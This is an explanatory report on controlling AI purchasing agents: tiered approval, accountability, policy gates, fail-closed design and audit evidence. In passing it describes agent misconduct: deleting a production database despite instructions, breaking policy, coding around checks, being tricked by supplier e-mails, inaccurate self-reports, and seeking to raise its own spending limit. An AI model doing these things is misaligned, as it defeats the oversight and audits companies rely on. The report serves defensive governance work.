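The OCC doesn't say who should approve uses in each tier. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to identify accountable executives and an owner for each use. Morrison Foerster adds that a bank may give someone authority to approve a system at each important stage of its life. A company can therefore choose who approves each tier. For example, it could let a department head approve Tier 4 uses, require the risk function to review Tier 3 uses, and send Tiers 1 and 2 to a committee.

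#### The purchasing agent before and after a change

The table applies the seven factors to the purchasing agent as the company first approved it, and then to the same agent with a tool that pays vendors' invoices.

| Factor | Orders up to EUR 5,000 without review | The same, plus paying invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Wrong goods or a poor price | Money sent to the wrong account |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel until the vendor ships | The company may never recover a payment |
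| Customer or financial impact | Commitments of up to EUR 1.85 million a day; no customers | Cash leaves the company as well |
| Autonomy | Nobody reviews 370 of 400 orders | Nobody reviews most orders or their payment |
| Data sensitivity | Prices and employees' requests | Vendors' bank details too |
| Explainability | Why it chose this vendor | Also why it considered the invoice correct |
| Provenance | A rented model | The same rented model |

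The original agent might belong in Tier 2 or Tier 3, but the right tier depends on the company. A retailer with sales of EUR 10 billion a year could absorb a bad day of EUR 1.85 million. At a furniture maker with sales of EUR 40 million, the agent could commit a year's revenue in 22 working days, which makes a good case for Tier 1. With the payment tool, the agent resembles the OCC's example of a payment bot acting alone. If no person approves the payments, anything below Tier 1 would be hard to defend at either company.

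The payment tool also combines duties that the company had kept separate. Previously, a finance clerk compared each invoice with the order and the delivery note before paying. If the agent both orders and pays, someone who sends a false invoice with new bank details has to deceive only the agent.

Raising the limit is a less obvious change. Suppose the purchasing department wants the agent to place orders of up to EUR 20,000 without review, and only four of its 400 daily orders exceed that amount. The other 396 could then commit the company to up to EUR 7.92 million a day, more than four times the original maximum. An engineer might make this change by editing one number in a settings file.

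The company needs fresh approval in both cases, even though the model is the same, because the people who signed agreed to a smaller delegation of authority. Steptoe make the same point about the OCC's method, noting that a change in an agent's authority or its ability to carry out transactions can materially alter the risk with no change to the model. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may reassess a use after any material change. Mayer Brown advise that any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy should go through change control, the formal process for reviewing alterations to a system.

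A company should decide in advance which changes count as material, because people who want a change tend to think it is small. Obvious candidates are a higher limit, a new tool, a wider group of users and the removal of a human review. Small changes can also add up. If the limit rises by EUR 1,000 every month, no single increase looks important, but the total is EUR 12,000 after a year. The company can catch this by comparing each new limit with the last one that received full approval, not with the previous month's.

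If the company changes the agent's model but not its authority, it must test the agent again. If the new results are as good as the old ones, the existing decision about the EUR 5,000 limit can stand.

### Responsibility without an agreed owner

All of these arrangements depend on the company knowing whose signature it needs, and IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* gives reason to doubt that companies do. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM between 14 and 24 September 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

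Of the executives, 98% said that their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a dedicated board committee for AI. They agreed much less about who answers for harm that an agent causes. Only 17% named the chief information officer or chief technology officer, which was the most common answer.

IBM sells AI technology and consulting, including help with governance, so it gains if executives worry about a gap. Market Business News adds that executives reported the answers themselves and nobody audited them. The survey covers only large organisations, and 35% of respondents said they were running agents in production. Many of the others may have been answering about a responsibility their company had not yet needed to assign.

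Going by the 17% figure, no role has become the usual owner, so an executive who moves between companies, or a supplier who sells to several, can't assume that the technology chief must sign. The other 83% of companies may still have clear owners. One may hold its head of operations responsible, and another its chief risk officer.

The gap between the two figures matters for sign-off because a board can't do the job of a named owner. The board is responsible for AI risk at almost every company in the survey, but the platform team still needs to know who may raise the purchasing agent's limit from day to day. If nobody has that authority by name, the decision tends to fall to whoever can change the setting. After a loss, the head of purchasing can then say that the technology department ran the agent, and the technology department can say that it built what purchasing asked for.

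A technology chief who is named by default may lack the knowledge or authority to decide what the controls should allow. In IBM's June survey, two-thirds of the technology executives said that their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. A chief information officer can answer for whether the gate works, but probably can't judge whether EUR 5,000 is the right limit for office supplies or overrule the head of purchasing about it. If that executive signs anyway, nobody has really decided whether the risk is acceptable.

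Other answers in the September survey suggest that companies often approve agents without a clear understanding of the risks they are accepting. Only 37% of the executives had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. When deployment moved faster than governance, 56% said they continued within agreed risk limits while governance adapted, and 33% delayed. Continuing can be sensible only if somebody with the authority to set those limits agreed them and knew roughly how much money the company could lose within them.

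### Personal accountability in the United Kingdom

British financial firms have the clearest rules on who is responsible for what. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start the role. The firm gives the regulator a statement of what that person is responsible for, and keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together.

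To penalise a senior manager for a breach in their area, the regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it. An earlier plan would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped it before it took effect.

The regime has no separate role for AI, so the senior manager who runs an activity is responsible for any agent that performs it. In many banks the purchasing agent would come under the chief operations role, which covers internal operations and technology. If the agent also paid invoices, the finance chief might share the responsibility, and the bank would have to decide before launch how to divide it. Senior managers do not have to approve every agent personally. Under the regulators' conduct rules, they may delegate, but they must choose a suitable person and oversee that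 person's work.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customer records to a new system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank managed its main IT supplier properly, and had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who approves an agent because its vendor says it is safe would be in a similar position.

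US rules give more of the responsibility to the board as a group. The OCC's 2014 guidelines set minimum standards for how the boards of certain large banks oversee the design and implementation of their risk governance frameworks. A director can meet those standards without being the named owner of any particular system.

Critics of personal liability argue that it makes executives cautious and encourages them to collect paperwork to defend themselves. This is a real drawback, especially if a manager refuses a useful agent because they would risk a penalty for the firm's benefit. Regulators have also brought few cases against senior managers, so the threat may weaken over time. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to lighten parts of the regime, for example by reducing the number of roles that need approval in advance, but the proposals kept the manager's duty to take reasonable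 steps.

A furniture maker has no such regulator, but it can borrow the statement of responsibilities. One page could name the executive who answers for the purchasing agent, the largest daily commitment that person has accepted, and the changes that require a new signature. The British regime also requires firms to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they need. An agent may well still be in use after the executive who approved it leaves, so the successor should review the limits and sign for them again.

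## How does a written rule become a limit the agent cannot exceed?

Once the finance director has approved the purchasing agent, the company has a written rule that a person must approve any order above EUR 5,000. The platform team then has to enforce it in the running system. Engineers can put the rule in the agent's instructions, in its permissions, in a policy gate that examines each action before it happens, or in a check that runs after it.

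### The same rule in four places

#### Instructions

The quickest option is to add the rule to the instructions the model receives with every task. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because it works only if the model complies. In one of its examples, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

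Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often instructions fail, using a public test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop under a written policy. A small open-weight model had the policy in its instructions, yet 66.3% of its changes to airline records and 30.8% of its changes in the shop broke the policy. Most often, it acted without the customer confirmation the policy required. The rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6% if one "yes" may cover several changes.

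The strongest current models would probably do better. But the purchasing agent handles about 30 orders above the limit each working day, so even a model that broke the rule on one in a thousand of them would let one through about every seven weeks.

These breaches are also hard to notice. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran the airline tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. In 78% of the failures, the records ended up wrong without an error message, because the airline's software carried out any properly formed request. An ordering system with no check of its own would accept a EUR 6,000 order in the same way, and the agent would report a successful purchase.

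#### Permissions

A written rule makes a breach less likely, and a company can turn it into a limit by restricting the agent's permissions. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe instructions as changing how likely an agent is to take each course of action, and access control as removing some of those courses of action. If the purchasing agent's account cannot edit the vendor list, the agent cannot add a vendor through that account, even if it misreads its instructions or is tricked by a supplier's e-mail.

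Permissions are usually too coarse to enforce the EUR 5,000 rule, though. The agent needs permission to create orders, and that permission normally covers orders of both EUR 50 and EUR 50,000. Similarly, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that a network rule letting an agent reach the payment system does not determine which payments it may make.

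#### A policy gate

A gate can enforce a written spending limit because it can read the amount of each order. Baracaldo recommends a three-part design from older access-control systems: a store holds the rules, a decision point compares each proposed action with them, and an enforcement point intercepts the action and applies the decision. If the limit is EUR 5,000 and the agent proposes an order for EUR 6,000, the enforcement point holds the order, the decision point checks it against the limit in the store, and the order waits for a manager.

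The gate that enforces a rule has to sit outside the agent. Oswal and Cadeddu regard checks inside the agent's own program as the weakest kind, because the same team changes the agent and the check in the same release, and one fault can disable both. An agent that can write and run code could also write code that avoids the check. A company can prevent this by giving the ordering system's password to the gate instead of the agent, so that the agent can order only through the gate, or by building the check into the ordering system itself.

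#### Checks afterwards

A nightly check would find the EUR 6,000 order, possibly after the vendor had shipped the goods. Kaptein and colleagues treat such checks as a fallback for companies that cannot intercept an agent's actions, for example because an outside service runs the agent and provides only its logs.

A company can use several of these at once. Including the limit in the model's instructions is still useful when a gate enforces it, because the model will propose fewer orders that the gate must stop and can warn the employee that approval will take time.

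### Koch's method for placing a rule

Some rules suit a gate better than others. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes a five-step method for deciding where each rule belongs and illustrates it with a purchasing agent. Koch starts from the premise that management standards for AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, set out what an organisation should achieve but contain nothing that software could execute. A company could satisfy such a standard while its agent had no effective limit. Koch has not tested the method in a company.

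1. **State the objective.** Here it is that a person approves purchases above EUR 5,000.
2. **Rewrite it as a precise control.** Koch uses seven entries: who acts, what they do, what the action affects, under what condition the rule applies, what the system decides, what evidence it leaves, and who owns the control. For this rule, the purchasing agent creates an order in the ordering system; if the amount exceeds EUR 5,000, the system holds the order for a manager and logs the approval; and the head of purchasing owns the rule.
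3. **Score how well software could enforce it while the agent runs.** Koch gives six criteria for this.
4. **Assign it to a layer.** The layers are the governance objective itself, the design of the system, enforcement at run time, and assurance, which includes audits and monitoring. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.
5. **Name the evidence and the owner.** If the log does not show who approved an order, an auditor will struggle to check the rule.

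The second step tends to expose gaps in the written policy. The sentence about EUR 5,000 does not specify whether the amount includes tax, or whether a manager may approve an order for goods they requested themselves. The engineer filling in the entries should get these answers from the head of purchasing instead of guessing.

Koch rates the vendor-list and EUR 5,000 approval rules as highly enforceable at run time, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly as poorly enforceable. The table applies the six criteria to each rule.

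| Criterion | Order only from approved vendors | Approval above EUR 5,000 | Rank suppliers fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must act | Before the order goes out | Before the order goes out | Often after many rankings |
| What software can see in advance | The vendor's number | The amount | One ranking, not the pattern |
| How exact the rule is | On the list or not | Above the limit or not | People disagree about what is fair |
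| Judgement needed | None | The manager supplies it | A great deal |
| Whether a mistake is reversible | Until the vendor ships | Until the vendor ships | Partly, in later rankings |
| Evidence | A match or a refusal | A logged approval | Open to dispute |

For the vendor list, Koch combines two layers. Engineers first limit the agent to the company's vendor directory, and the gate then checks the vendor's number before each order. The EUR 5,000 rule should be enforced mainly at run time. For the fairness rule, the company designs the ranking method carefully, audits the results periodically and has a person review the exceptions.

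A gate can check a rule that no supplier may receive more than 40% of orders. Such a rule might be worth having, but it doesn't ensure fairness, because the agent could obey it while ranking every new supplier last. If the company used the rule as its fairness control, the risk committee would see the control working perfectly even though the agent was still treating new suppliers unfairly. Koch warns about this kind of narrowing, in which a broad requirement becomes a misleading rule of thumb.

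### When the translation goes wrong

Even an exact rule can change meaning when it is turned into software. Yu and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to draft gate rules from a written policy, then checks the drafts without using a model. From the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", it produced a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever a booking is in basic economy. The checks confirmed that the tool existed and that it received the booking number the rule needed. But customers also use that tool to upgrade their cabin without changing flights, which the policy allows, and the gate refused some of those upgrades.

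Other draft rules could not have worked at all. The shop's policy required the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else, and one draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that identify customers. Of the draft rules, 29 of the 79 for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop had structural defects. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function.

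Structural checks can miss a rule that runs without error but does the opposite of what the policy intends. A telephone company's policy told the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The program instead banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the gate, where the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

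With the checked rules in place, breaches fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes at the airline, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. The airline agent made only a third as many changes because the gate refused 226 attempts, but it completed at least as many tasks as before. Over half of the remaining breaches in the shop involved two clauses that the program had never turned into rules, one on where refunds go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. A gate can block only what its rules cover, so a platform team needs a list of the policy's clauses that shows which ones have no rule.

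### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A gate that checks each order separately would let both EUR 4,500 laptop orders through, so it also needs to check earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues formally describe rules that depend on earlier steps.

They call the steps an agent has taken on a task its path. Each step has a type, such as a database query, along with an input and an output. Before the agent takes its next step, the gate evaluates each policy as a function:

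π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path so far, s is the proposed step, and Σ is a set of facts the company tracks across all its agents. The function returns the probability that the step would break the policy. It must be deterministic, meaning the same four inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce any decision later.

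In the laptop example, the policy is the rewritten rule that adds up all orders from one request. The first order brings the total to EUR 4,500, so the result is 0 and the order goes out. The second brings it to EUR 9,000 with no approval in the path, so the result is 1 and the gate holds the order. If a manager approves the order, the approval becomes a step in the path and the result changes to 0.

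In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent has permission to read a customer database and to send e-mail, both harmless in ordinary use. If it reads confidential records and then e-mails someone outside the company, it may have leaked them. Their policy scores an external e-mail by dividing the sensitivity of the most confidential data the agent has read by the highest level on the company's scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, for example, any external e-mail scores 0.75 after the agent has read level 3 data, and 0 if it has read only public price lists.

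The gate needs the shared facts in Σ to detect a breach that is spread across several paths. For example, an employee could ask two different agents for one laptop each, and each agent's path would show one acceptable order. To catch this, the gate would need a running total for the employee across all agents.

Under this definition, a permission is a policy that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step. An instruction doesn't evaluate anything, so it is not a policy. Any rule that depends on earlier steps therefore needs a check while the agent is running.

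When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If three policies each return 0.1, the combined score is about 0.27, and if ten do, it is about 0.65. A company with many mild policies could therefore block actions that none of them would block alone. The score is a true probability only if the breaches are independent, and rules about the same order are often related. The formula has had little practical testing. The paper reports no experiments, and Kyvvu, the company behind the paper's own gate, treats the results as indicators of severity because it lacks the data to calibrate them.

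This hardly matters for most company rules, because the result is either 0 or 1. The gate can also store a few running values, such as the total ordered for each request and whether a manager has approved it, instead of rereading the whole path.

### How a gate reaches a decision

Several rules can apply to the same order and point in different directions, and the gate then needs a fixed way to settle the matter. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gate with three possible outcomes: deny, review by a person, and allow. It works through them in that order:

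- If any applicable rule denies the action, the gate denies it.
- If no rule denies it but a rule calls for review, required evidence is missing, or no rule covers the action, the gate sends it to a person.
- Otherwise, the gate allows it.

Suppose the agent proposes a EUR 6,000 order for office supplies from a vendor the company has barred. One rule allows orders for office supplies, another requires review above EUR 5,000, and a third denies any order from a barred vendor. The gate denies the order, whichever rule comes first in the file. If the gate applied the first matching rule, an engineer who rearranged the file could accidentally change the decision.

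Giving denial rules priority can occasionally cause harm. Baracaldo gives the example of one policy that forbids an agent to send e-mail and another that requires it to alert an emergency contact when somebody is in danger. Hospitals handle similar conflicts with "break-the-glass" rules, which let a doctor open a normally restricted record in an emergency. A company that gives denial rules priority should write such exceptions into the denial rules.

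#### Typed evidence

A rule can require particular documents before the gate allows an action. The evidence is typed, meaning that only an acceptable document of the required kind counts. If the rule for a new vendor requires a signed credit check, ten favorable e-mails about the vendor cannot replace it. The gate also checks whether each document is current, properly signed, from an authoritative source and consistent with the others.

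Part of that judgement relies on a small statistical model that scores each document, and the gate accepts documents that score above a threshold. The model cannot authorise anything, but a convincing forgery could still get a high score. A platform team could reduce this risk by having the gate fetch documents from the company's records rather than from the agent.

#### Replayable records

For every decision, the gate records the evidence, the rules that applied, the reasons and a digital fingerprint of the rule set in force. If the company raises its limit in June, an auditor can rerun an order from March under the March rules and should get the same result. Each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old record creates a mismatch with the next. Someone with full control of the archive could still rewrite the later records to match, so the company should keep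 a recent fingerprint outside the archive or have the gate sign its records with a protected key.

### A test with 60,000 simulated cases

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the gate on 60,000 artificial cases from five fields, including healthcare and financial services. The cases included outdated documents, forged signatures, conflicting rules and unfamiliar actions. The gate gave the correct answer in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that it should have stopped or sent to a person. A simpler system based only on users' roles was right in 58.6% of cases and wrongly allowed an action in 50.5%.

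They also removed parts of the gate one at a time. The gate wrongly allowed an action in 28.7% of cases without the evidence requirement, 21.2% without the rule that denial comes first, and 12.8% without automatic review of unfamiliar actions.

These results show that the software follows its rules as designed, even when someone tries to mislead it. They don't show that a company's rules are right, because the researchers generated the correct answers from a policy built on the same ideas about evidence and review as the gate. That policy also favored the gate in the comparison with role-based permissions, because many cases depended on evidence that such permissions ignore. The simulated cases leave out much of what happens in a real company, such as unwritten customs and staff who label an urgent order as routine. The researchers also assumed that nobody had tampered with the gate, its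 rules or its signing keys.

A second test is more informative about everyday use. Two people independently judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on all of them, with 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. The gate again allowed nothing that it should have stopped, but it needlessly sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to a person for review. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model given the same cases, also allowed nothing improper and made four errors, compared with the gate's 30.

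This result shows that fixed rules do not always judge better than a model. But the company can correct the gate's rules behind the 30 reviews and know that the correction will apply every time. Gemma's good record on 150 cases does not guarantee that it will judge the next one correctly, and a cleverly worded request might change its answer. A company could use a model to suggest better rules and leave the final decision to the gate.

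### What enforcement costs

#### Delay and extra software

A gate with fixed rules adds very little delay. Yu and colleagues measured about three millionths of a second per decision. The VeriWeave service, which also handles the network request and writes the record, averaged about 10 thousandths of a second under light load. At that speed, it would add about four seconds in total to the purchasing agent's 400 daily orders. A second language model that reads the conversation before each change is much slower. In Yu and colleagues' test, it made the average simulated conversation 74% longer. The longest delay by far is usually the wait for a manager's approval.

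Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company Aurite AI builds gates of this kind, say the largest obstacle to adoption they have met is the additional component their system needs beside every agent to prove its identity. The first agent under a gate also takes several times as much code as the same agent without one, although later agents can reuse most of that code. They concede that simpler checks inside the agent are enough when it has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with no outside parties and will never have to prove its conduct to anyone. The purchasing agent does not meet these conditions, because it deals with vendors, and auditors will ask about its orders.

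#### Refused legitimate work

A gate can also block correct actions. Reddy and colleagues wrote five gates by hand for the airline tasks and compared each refusal with the correct solution. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it refused, but the baggage-charge gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. A set of four gates that included both still raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, so a good overall result can hide a bad rule. The platform team should review each rule's refusals separately.

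Some agents also handle refusals badly. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed in all five attempts. A company can limit retries and then pass the task to an employee.

#### Outages

If the gate stops working, the company can halt every agent that depends on it (failing closed) or let them continue unchecked (failing open). Suppose the purchasing agent places its 400 orders over an eight-hour day and the gate goes down for two hours. About 100 orders wait if the gate fails closed, but if it fails open they go out unchecked, including seven or eight that needed approval.

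Reddy and colleagues let their gates fail open, allowing actions through when a gate breaks, so that a programming error would not block valid work. That is reasonable in an experiment. Kaptein and colleagues accept only gates that fail closed by default, blocking actions instead, where a regulator requires guarantees. Oswal and Cadeddu also prefer failing closed, but point out that the gate must then be as reliable as the most critical system it governs. Paper and printer parts can wait two hours if the gate fails, but a bank whose agents release customers' payments might need a second gate ready to take over.

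### Who may change the rules

Keeping the rules separate from the agent makes them easy to update, which is also a danger. Raising the limit to EUR 20,000 needs new approval because it gives the agent more authority, but an engineer who can edit the rule store could make the change in seconds without it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a change to the rules takes effect for all agents at once.

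The engineer who edits the store should apply exactly what the approver signed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues include changes to a gate's rules among the actions that should always need a second person's agreement. The agent must not have permission to edit the store. Otherwise, an agent whose order was blocked might propose raising the limit to finish its task.

The approver also needs to know what the change would do in practice. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running the old and new rules on the same cases and listing the decisions that differ. If the company did this for the EUR 20,000 limit, using a month of 20 working days, the list would contain about 520 orders, because about 26 a day would no longer go to a person.

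The company can then try new rules in shadow mode, in which the gate records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. This would reveal the problem with a rule like the telephone company's ban on payment requests before it stopped real work. If a new rule replaces an existing limit, the old limit should stay in force during the trial. Each version of the rules needs its own number and date, so that an auditor can tell which one applied to an order. The auditor will also want proof that the gate worked throughout the period, which the version history does not supply.

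Additions to the approved vendor list need a second person's approval too, because they also change what the gate allows.

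## What evidence shows that a control is in place and working?

Financial auditors and security assessors have long had rules about what counts as evidence that a control works. Most of those rules suit AI agents, but they fit badly when the control is the model's own behaviour, because a model can pass a test 300 times and fail it the next time.

### What financial auditors accept

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2201* covers audits of the controls behind a company's financial reports. These often include controls over purchases.

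An auditor tests a control's design by questioning staff, watching them work and reading documents, often in a walkthrough that follows one transaction from start to finish. An auditor who followed the EUR 9,000 laptop request this way would have seen the flaw, because the request ended in two EUR 4,500 orders with no approval.

To test operation, the auditor has four methods, which PCAOB lists in order of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

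1. Inquiry: the auditor asks the head of purchasing whether managers approve large orders.
2. Observation: the auditor watches a manager approve one.
3. Inspection: the auditor reads the approval records.
4. Re-performance: the auditor takes a set of past orders, works out independently which ones needed approval, and compares the answer with what happened.

Asking people about a control is never enough to conclude that it is effective. An auditor also may not infer from a good result that the control works. If the year's accounts contain no bad purchases, the control may have stopped them, or the agent may never have proposed any. The PCAOB therefore requires the auditor to test the control directly.

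The amount of evidence should rise with the risk, so an auditor would gather more evidence that the purchasing agent's limit works once the agent could also pay invoices. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than that it works. One unapproved order for EUR 6,000 proves a breach, but finding a hundred orders that were held for approval only makes it more likely that the others were held too. A single breach doesn't necessarily mean the control is ineffective, because the PCAOB accepts that an effective control can have some deviations.

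How long a control must have worked depends on what the auditor needs it for. An auditor who gives an opinion on a company's controls as of 31 December needs evidence that they worked for long enough before that date, which may be less than the whole year. The approval check that was off for eleven working days in March could pass, since it had been running again for nine months by 31 December. But an auditor who wants to rely on the check when auditing the whole year's purchases needs it to have worked all year, and would have to examine the March orders some other way.

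### Examine, interview and test

Security assessors in the US government use a similar scheme. NIST publishes a catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, and procedures for assessing them, SP 800-53A. In its glossary, NIST defines a *security control assessment* as determining how far controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome.

The assessor can examine, interview or test. Examining includes both reading documents and watching activities or mechanisms, according to NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*. Interviewing corresponds to the auditor's inquiry. In a test, the assessor exercises something under specified conditions and compares its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour, according to NIST's glossary entry *Test*. For example, the assessor could send a EUR 6,000 order to see whether the system holds it.

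PCAOB ranks its methods, while NIST lets assessors choose among its methods and set the depth and coverage of each. For documents, the shallowest review looks for obvious errors and omissions, and the deepest is a thorough analysis. Coverage ranges from a representative sample to one large enough for a comprehensive assessment. NIST wrote worked assessment cases for an older edition of the catalogue and will not write new ones, but assessors may still use them as models. The current edition of SP 800-53A dates from January 2022, and assessors can also tailor its procedures, according to Pillitteri of NIST.

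Software can do some of this work. In an automated assessment, a program compares the desired state of a system with its actual state (NIST, 2016). The platform team could run an hourly program to test whether the approval check is on and its limit is still EUR 5,000. It would have reported the March failure within an hour, and its stored results would give the auditor evidence for every hour of the year.

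### Why software can need few test cases

A program that compares each order with the EUR 5,000 limit gives the same answer for the same amount until somebody changes the program, so repeating an identical test adds almost no evidence. If a clerk checked the orders, an auditor would sample many decisions across the year, because a clerk's care can vary from day to day.

The auditor should instead choose a few cases that differ from one another. For the purchasing agent's gate, these might be an order for exactly EUR 5,000, one for EUR 5,000.01, one in US dollars, and two smaller orders from the same request. Another useful case is a EUR 6,000 order with a EUR 2,000 credit for returned goods, which brings the total down to EUR 4,000. The PCAOB similarly warns about controls whose programmers assumed that every amount would be positive.

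The PCAOB calls its version of this approach benchmarking. An auditor tests an automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the test, but must verify that it has not changed since the baseline. The auditor must also keep testing the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations, and those general controls must be effective. An auditor who relied on the February test without checking the record of software updates would have missed the March outage.

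The data a program uses can also change while the program stays the same. PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. The gate likewise depends on the number 5,000 and the approved vendor list. If someone adds a fraudulent vendor to the list, the agent can order from that vendor even though the gate's code still matches the baseline.

An auditor has to test an instruction to a language model more like a control performed by a clerk than like an automated control, even though the model runs on a computer. A few test cases are acceptable for an automated control because the program will treat the next order just as it treated the last one of the same kind. There is no such assurance with a language model, so testing the instruction once is not enough.

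### Evidence for the EUR 5,000 rule

A company might offer several kinds of evidence that its agent cannot exceed EUR 5,000 without approval. From weakest to strongest, they are a policy document, a screenshot of the setting, an exported configuration file, the gate's log of orders it held or refused, and a live attempt to place a forbidden order. The table shows how each applies to three failures of this rule: the split laptop orders, the check that engineers built into the web page but not into the agent's route, and the March outage.

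| Evidence | Would it reveal the split orders? | The unchecked route? | The March outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Yes, if the reader notices that the rule treats each order separately | No | No |
| Screenshot | Probably not | No | Only if someone took it during the outage |
| Exported configuration | Yes, if it includes the rule's logic | Only if it lists the routes the rule covers | Only with a history of changes |
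| Log of held or refused orders | No, because the gate never held them | Yes, if the auditor notices that none came from the agent | Yes |
| Live attempt | Yes, if the tester splits an order | Yes, if the tester uses the agent's route | Only if the tester tried during the outage |

An auditor would start with the policy document, which is useful for judging a control's design but provides almost no evidence that the control is operating.

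A screenshot shows a setting at only one moment. It may come from a test system, or someone may have corrected the setting just before taking it. The consultancy Apparens describes companies completing documents the week before an external review and backdating risk assessments. This is a practitioner's account without figures, but the incentive is plausible.

An exported configuration file is better because it can carry the rule's full logic, a version number and a date. The auditor should export it personally or watch someone do it. Even then, the file shows only what engineers told the gate to do. The ordering system might still accept orders that never reach the gate.

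The log is the best of the five kinds of evidence for showing whether a control worked over a whole period. The gate should hold about 30 orders every working day, so eleven days with none would stand out in a simple chart. The log is less informative about an agent that rarely reaches its limit, because a month without refusals may mean that the agent behaved well or that its orders bypassed the gate. Each entry should also identify the agent, as *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) recommends for controls over which documents an AI system may retrieve.

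#### The live attempt

A live attempt gives the strongest evidence that the limit holds at the time of the test, provided it tests the gate and not the model. If the tester asks the agent to buy a EUR 6,000 machine and the agent declines because of its instructions, the order never reaches the gate. The tester should send the order directly to the gate, using the agent's own account and connection. A test from an engineer's account would prove little, because that account may have different permissions.

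The test order might go through, so the company should agree the test with a vendor beforehand and be ready to cancel the order. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them, and this helps with live tests too. If the platform team knows that the auditor tries a EUR 6,000 order every 1 February, the test mainly shows whether the control works on that date.

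Platform engineers should test their own gate, but an external auditor needs someone else to repeat at least some of those tests. Under PCAOB rules, the auditor should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are.

#### The agent's own report

Some agents end each task with a summary, such as "I placed one order for EUR 4,200 with an approved vendor, in line with policy." A company that collects 400 of these a day still has only weak evidence of compliance, because the agent is reporting on its own work. Auditors would class the summaries as answers to an inquiry, their weakest method of gathering evidence.

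An agent's summaries of its own actions are in some ways weaker evidence than an employee's answers. The model writes a summary from the text it has in front of it, which may not include what the ordering system did afterwards. After a silent failure like those in Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent has nothing to report. And if a supplier's e-mail has tricked the agent into placing a bad order, the same e-mail may affect how the agent describes that order.

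Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, treats an agent's report of its actions as a claim and recommends relying on the log of the system that received the action, stored where the agent cannot reach it. Parnes co-founded a security firm, but the advice costs little to follow. If an agent places orders, for example, the ordering system already records them, and the company only has to make sure the agent cannot edit those records. The agent's report can still help an investigator work out why it chose a particular vendor.

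### Checking every route to the ordering system

A control has no effect on actions that bypass it. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) lists conditions that must hold before a company can say that its design guarantees control over an agent. Every path by which the agent can act must pass through a correct enforcement point, the signing keys must not be compromised, and the action carried out must be identical to the action checked. Goujon, who works for IBM in France, offers a conceptual model with no measurements, but the conditions are a good list of things to test.

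To check the paths, an auditor needs a list of all the ways to buy something. The platform team's diagram is a poor starting point because it contains the routes the engineers remember. The ordering system's own table of permissions is better, since it contains every account that can create an order. For the purchasing agent's company, the search might turn up the following:

- the agent's connection through the gate
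- the web page that employees use
- a monthly file of standing orders that the system imports automatically
- an old test account whose password still works
- suppliers' websites that hold the company's card details
- e-mail, if the agent can send it and some vendors accept orders that way

Some of the routes an agent could use to place an order would not appear in the ordering system's permissions, so the auditor also has to check which tools, websites and passwords the agent can reach. The tester then tries a forbidden order through every route open to the agent. If an order goes through, the company has to close that route or put a gate on it.

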